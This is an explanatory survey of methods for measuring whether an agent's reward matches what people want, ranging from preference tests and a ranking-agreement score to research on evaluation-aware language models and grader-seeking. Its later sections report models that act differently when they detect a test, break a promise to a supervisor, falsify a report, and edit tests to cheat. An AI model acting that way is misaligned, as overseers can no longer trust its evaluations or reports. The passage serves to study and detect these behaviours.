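When a person can't write down their reward function, an algorithm can ask them to choose between pairs of trajectories and estimate their reward weights from the answers. It then removes any redundant questions, along with those where the estimated difference in reward is below ε, since a robot could get these wrong without much harm. The remaining questions and the person's answers make up the test. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot reward correctly. One of these tests had six questions, selected from 100 that the simulated person had answered.

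In a pilot study with real human preferences, which the researchers supplied themselves, the best accuracy was 72 per cent. They counted a reward as aligned if the best trajectory under it looked reasonable, but they recognise that such a reward might still be wrong in states a reasonable driver seldom reaches. The pilot shows that the procedure can run on human answers, but it provides little evidence of how reliable the result would be.

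Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build environments needs only two to check a robot's behaviour in every environment with the same states and human reward. The proof reuses Amin and Singh's gamble between the best and the worst state. In one environment, the odds in every state are slightly too poor for the person to gamble, so the robot should stay put everywhere. In the other, the odds are slightly better than the person needs, so the robot should gamble everywhere. A robot that does both must value each state almost exactly as the person does.

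Amin and Singh needed more experiments for larger environments because they were trying to discover a reward, while this tester only checks a known one. The tester must see the robot's whole policy in both environments, and the rewards must depend only on the state, which excludes the trip reward.

### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A test that a robot either passes or fails cannot show which of two imperfect rewards is better. Brown and colleagues' definition also considers only the best policies, although a robot that is still learning will follow many worse ones along the way. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a graded score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or lotteries between trajectories. The reward function ranks the same items by expected return, and a standard measure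 of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b, compares the two:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

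In their example, a reward for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A lottery with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

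Without the lottery, the score would have been 1, because the person and the reward both rank a safe trip first and a crash last. Only the lottery shows that the crash penalty is too small. That penalty would have to be above 90 for the reward to favour staying parked.

The two-room example shows how much the score depends on the choice of trajectories. Suppose the person has the stay reward and the robot has the trip reward. With the door open, the person compares three trajectories: going back and forth, crossing once and staying in Y, and never leaving X. The person ranks crossing once first and is indifferent between the other two. The robot's reward ranks going back and forth first, crossing once second and never leaving X last. The two rankings agree on one pair and disagree on another, and only the person's ranking ties the third, so the score is 0. With the door locked, the person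 could rank crossing immediately first, crossing after one step second and never crossing last. The robot's reward would give the same order, so the score would be 1.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that rescaling a reward never changes its score, and that potential shaping doesn't either if the two items in each pair share a starting state or a distribution of starting states. They recommend using different kinds of trajectories, such as ones from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test grid, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

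They then tested whether the coefficient helps engineers. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning chose one reward function from each of several pairs, for an agent that looks for food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The participants learned what a domain expert wanted from a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips.

| What participants saw besides the ranking | Picked the reward that trained better policies | Workload (1 to 7) |
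|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The reward functions and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The same, with a chart comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

More than half of the participants did no better than chance when they had only the reward functions. Participants also took about half as long on average with the coefficient, but this difference wasn't statistically significant and doesn't include the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

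In this study, a formula stood in for the expert. It ranked the trajectories by how long the agent went without hunger, and the researchers judged the trained policies by the same measure. The results therefore show that engineers choose better rewards when they have a score based on a correct ranking, but not that a real expert's ranking would be accurate enough. Muslimani and colleagues also warn that the coefficient could mislead a designer if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they really want.

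### What people think the robot wants

A person can also have the wrong idea of the robot's reward. Sanneman and Shah propose three tests for this, besides the one in which the person demonstrates the best behaviour. In the first, the person explains in their own words how the robot makes decisions. In the second, they pick the relevant features from a list and give them weights. Both tests produce a set of features and a set of comparisons between their weights. The score is the number of these items that the person and the robot share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. For example, if a robot's reward includes speed and noise, with more weight on speed, it has three items. A person who mentions only speed shares one of them and scores 1/3. In the third test, the person picks the best of several trajectories, and the score is the share of correct choices.

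Sanneman and Shah group the first two tests as questions about features and the other two as questions about behaviour. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), examined four measures of reward alignment in an experiment with people. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind a larger set of scores, found two. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's. Policy alignment is how similar their policies are for a given reward. The two resemble the parameter-based and reward-based measures that Wilde and Alonso-Mora found to predict each other poorly.

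A person can have either kind of alignment without the other. Someone who thinks that a robot with the trip reward has the stay reward would demonstrate perfect behaviour behind the locked door, but they would pick the wrong feature from a list, scoring 0, and could not correct the robot's reward. Someone else might know that the robot gets 1 for each trip but not realise that it can go back to X to make another. They would score 1 on the feature test but could not predict what the robot would do. With the door open, they would demonstrate crossing once and staying in Y, which would score 0.75.

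An explanation can therefore describe the reward or show what follows from it. Sanneman and Shah list three ways to do each. A robot could describe its reward by presenting all the features and weights, only the most important ones, or broader concepts that combine several features. It could show what follows from the reward by demonstrating its best and worst trajectories, showing what it would do in states where a mistake would have serious consequences, or breaking down an action's value by feature. For the locked rooms, describing the reward would work better than demonstrating it.

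Explaining everything may be unnecessary if the person already knows most of it. Sanneman and Shah describe a robot from a 2019 study by Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes that infers a reward from the person's actions and then explains what the person seems to be missing. This inference is a form of IRL, so it can miss a misunderstanding that doesn't show in the person's behaviour. The participants rated how helpful, sociable and intelligent the robot was, but a person can like an explanation and still have the wrong reward in mind, a mistake that Sanneman and Shah's tests could detect.

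Sanneman later compared many kinds of explanation in a series of experiments. The results suggest a trade-off, because direct and complete information about the reward also gives people more work. Explanations that used broader concepts were a promising compromise, but the right concepts depended on the task, the setting and the user.

### An agent that can tell when it is being tested

Every test that relies on a robot's behaviour or answers assumes that the robot would act the same way outside the test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what follows when this assumption fails for large language models, which may pick up on the wording or format of a test. The paper calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal, even an unreliable one, that carries information about whether it is being evaluated.

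Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about the agent's goals or values. A test cannot tell them apart if they give every possible set of results D the same probability:

P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′)

The trip and stay rewards meet this condition behind the locked door, and adding a handle on Y's side is enough to tell them apart. This may not work if the agent is evaluation-aware. A mover with the trip reward might notice the new handle, guess that it was a test, and stay in Y until the observer left. Further changes to the rooms would not help, because the mover could treat them as tests too.

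Santos-Grueiro proves that if an agent can detect a finite test and is flexible enough to follow one policy during it and another outside it, good behaviour on the test shows only that the agent belongs to a class of agents that all behave well under the test's conditions. Some of them may behave differently elsewhere. The agent need not be scheming. A model that had learned good behaviour only for prompts that look like a benchmark would look the same within the test as a model that was hiding something.

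To show that such agents can exist, the paper describes a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, that was given simple fine-tuning. The model complied perfectly when the prompt made it obvious that it was being evaluated, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied this. Because the model was deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the problem, but not how common the problem is.

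The theorem applies when a tester has only the agent's behaviour or answers to go on, as with a language model that has no separate reward function to inspect. It doesn't affect the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, EPIC or STARC in this way, because they evaluate a reward function directly, and a function returns the same number whether or not anyone is testing it. Brown and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that the robot's reward contains only features that the person knows about. If the robot's reward also depended on whether someone was watching, the robot could pass their six-question test and still drive badly afterwards. Asking more questions makes a robot less likely to pass by luck, but it doesn't help if the robot recognises the questions.

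In Santos-Grueiro's account, behavioural tests can still reveal specific failures and measure how often an agent complies under known conditions. To establish more, an evaluator would need information beyond the agent's inputs and outputs.

### Making two objectives conflict

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) get some of that information by changing what a model believes. Developers train language models by reinforcement learning with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour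 changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

If a prompt simply tells the model what the grader wants, the model may not believe it, or it may recognise a test and act on what it thinks the evaluator wants. In one transcript the researchers picked out, a model sided with users over the grader because it expected graders to reward that choice.

They instead fine-tune the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, from a fictional world where the belief is true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model cannot just imitate what it has read.

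Changing one belief at a time didn't work, because when the documents mentioned only one authority, a model trained to please somebody else could appear to follow that authority. For example, the researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. It learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

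Højmark and colleagues solved this by giving two authorities opposite preferences. They train one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers a style f while the developer prefers the alternative, and another copy to believe the reverse. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses f and R₂ is how often the second copy does, the measure is

gap = log [R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log [R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. Log-odds keep the measure informative when a model already uses a style almost always or almost never. Most of the experiments tested choices in Python code where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks, because a model then has little other reason to switch.

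To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues argue that this version had not learned its role well, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. The measure could also favour one authority because the documents about it are more convincing. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of a single gap.

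They looked for such a change in four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, the leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps between the other three changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

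In the clearest example, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often each snapshot broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The first column shows that the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A tester who saw only the second column would have missed this and thought that training had made the model more honest. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

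Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided an independent check. Both had learned during training to cheat at programming tasks by editing the tests. On one coding feature, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

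This method can separate objectives that ordinary tests cannot because it creates a situation in which the two objectives require different actions, much as the handle does for the trip reward and the stay reward. Here the situation exists only in the model's beliefs, so the prompt need not contain anything that would reveal the purpose of the test. The tester must be able to retrain the model, which puts the method outside the purely behavioural tests that Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers.

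The method still depends on the model not noticing that a belief has been implanted, and Højmark and colleagues say that a more capable model might notice and hide its real preferences. A gap of zero is also hard to interpret, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs enough. The researchers had to adjust their procedure many times before it worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the documents during more complex tasks. The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

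The measure compares only the authorities the researchers included, so it can show that the grader has more influence than the leadership, but it cannot rule out that something else has more influence than both. It also cannot distinguish a model whose goal is the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Both follow the grader while it is present, but the second has no reason to continue once the grader can no longer affect that other goal.
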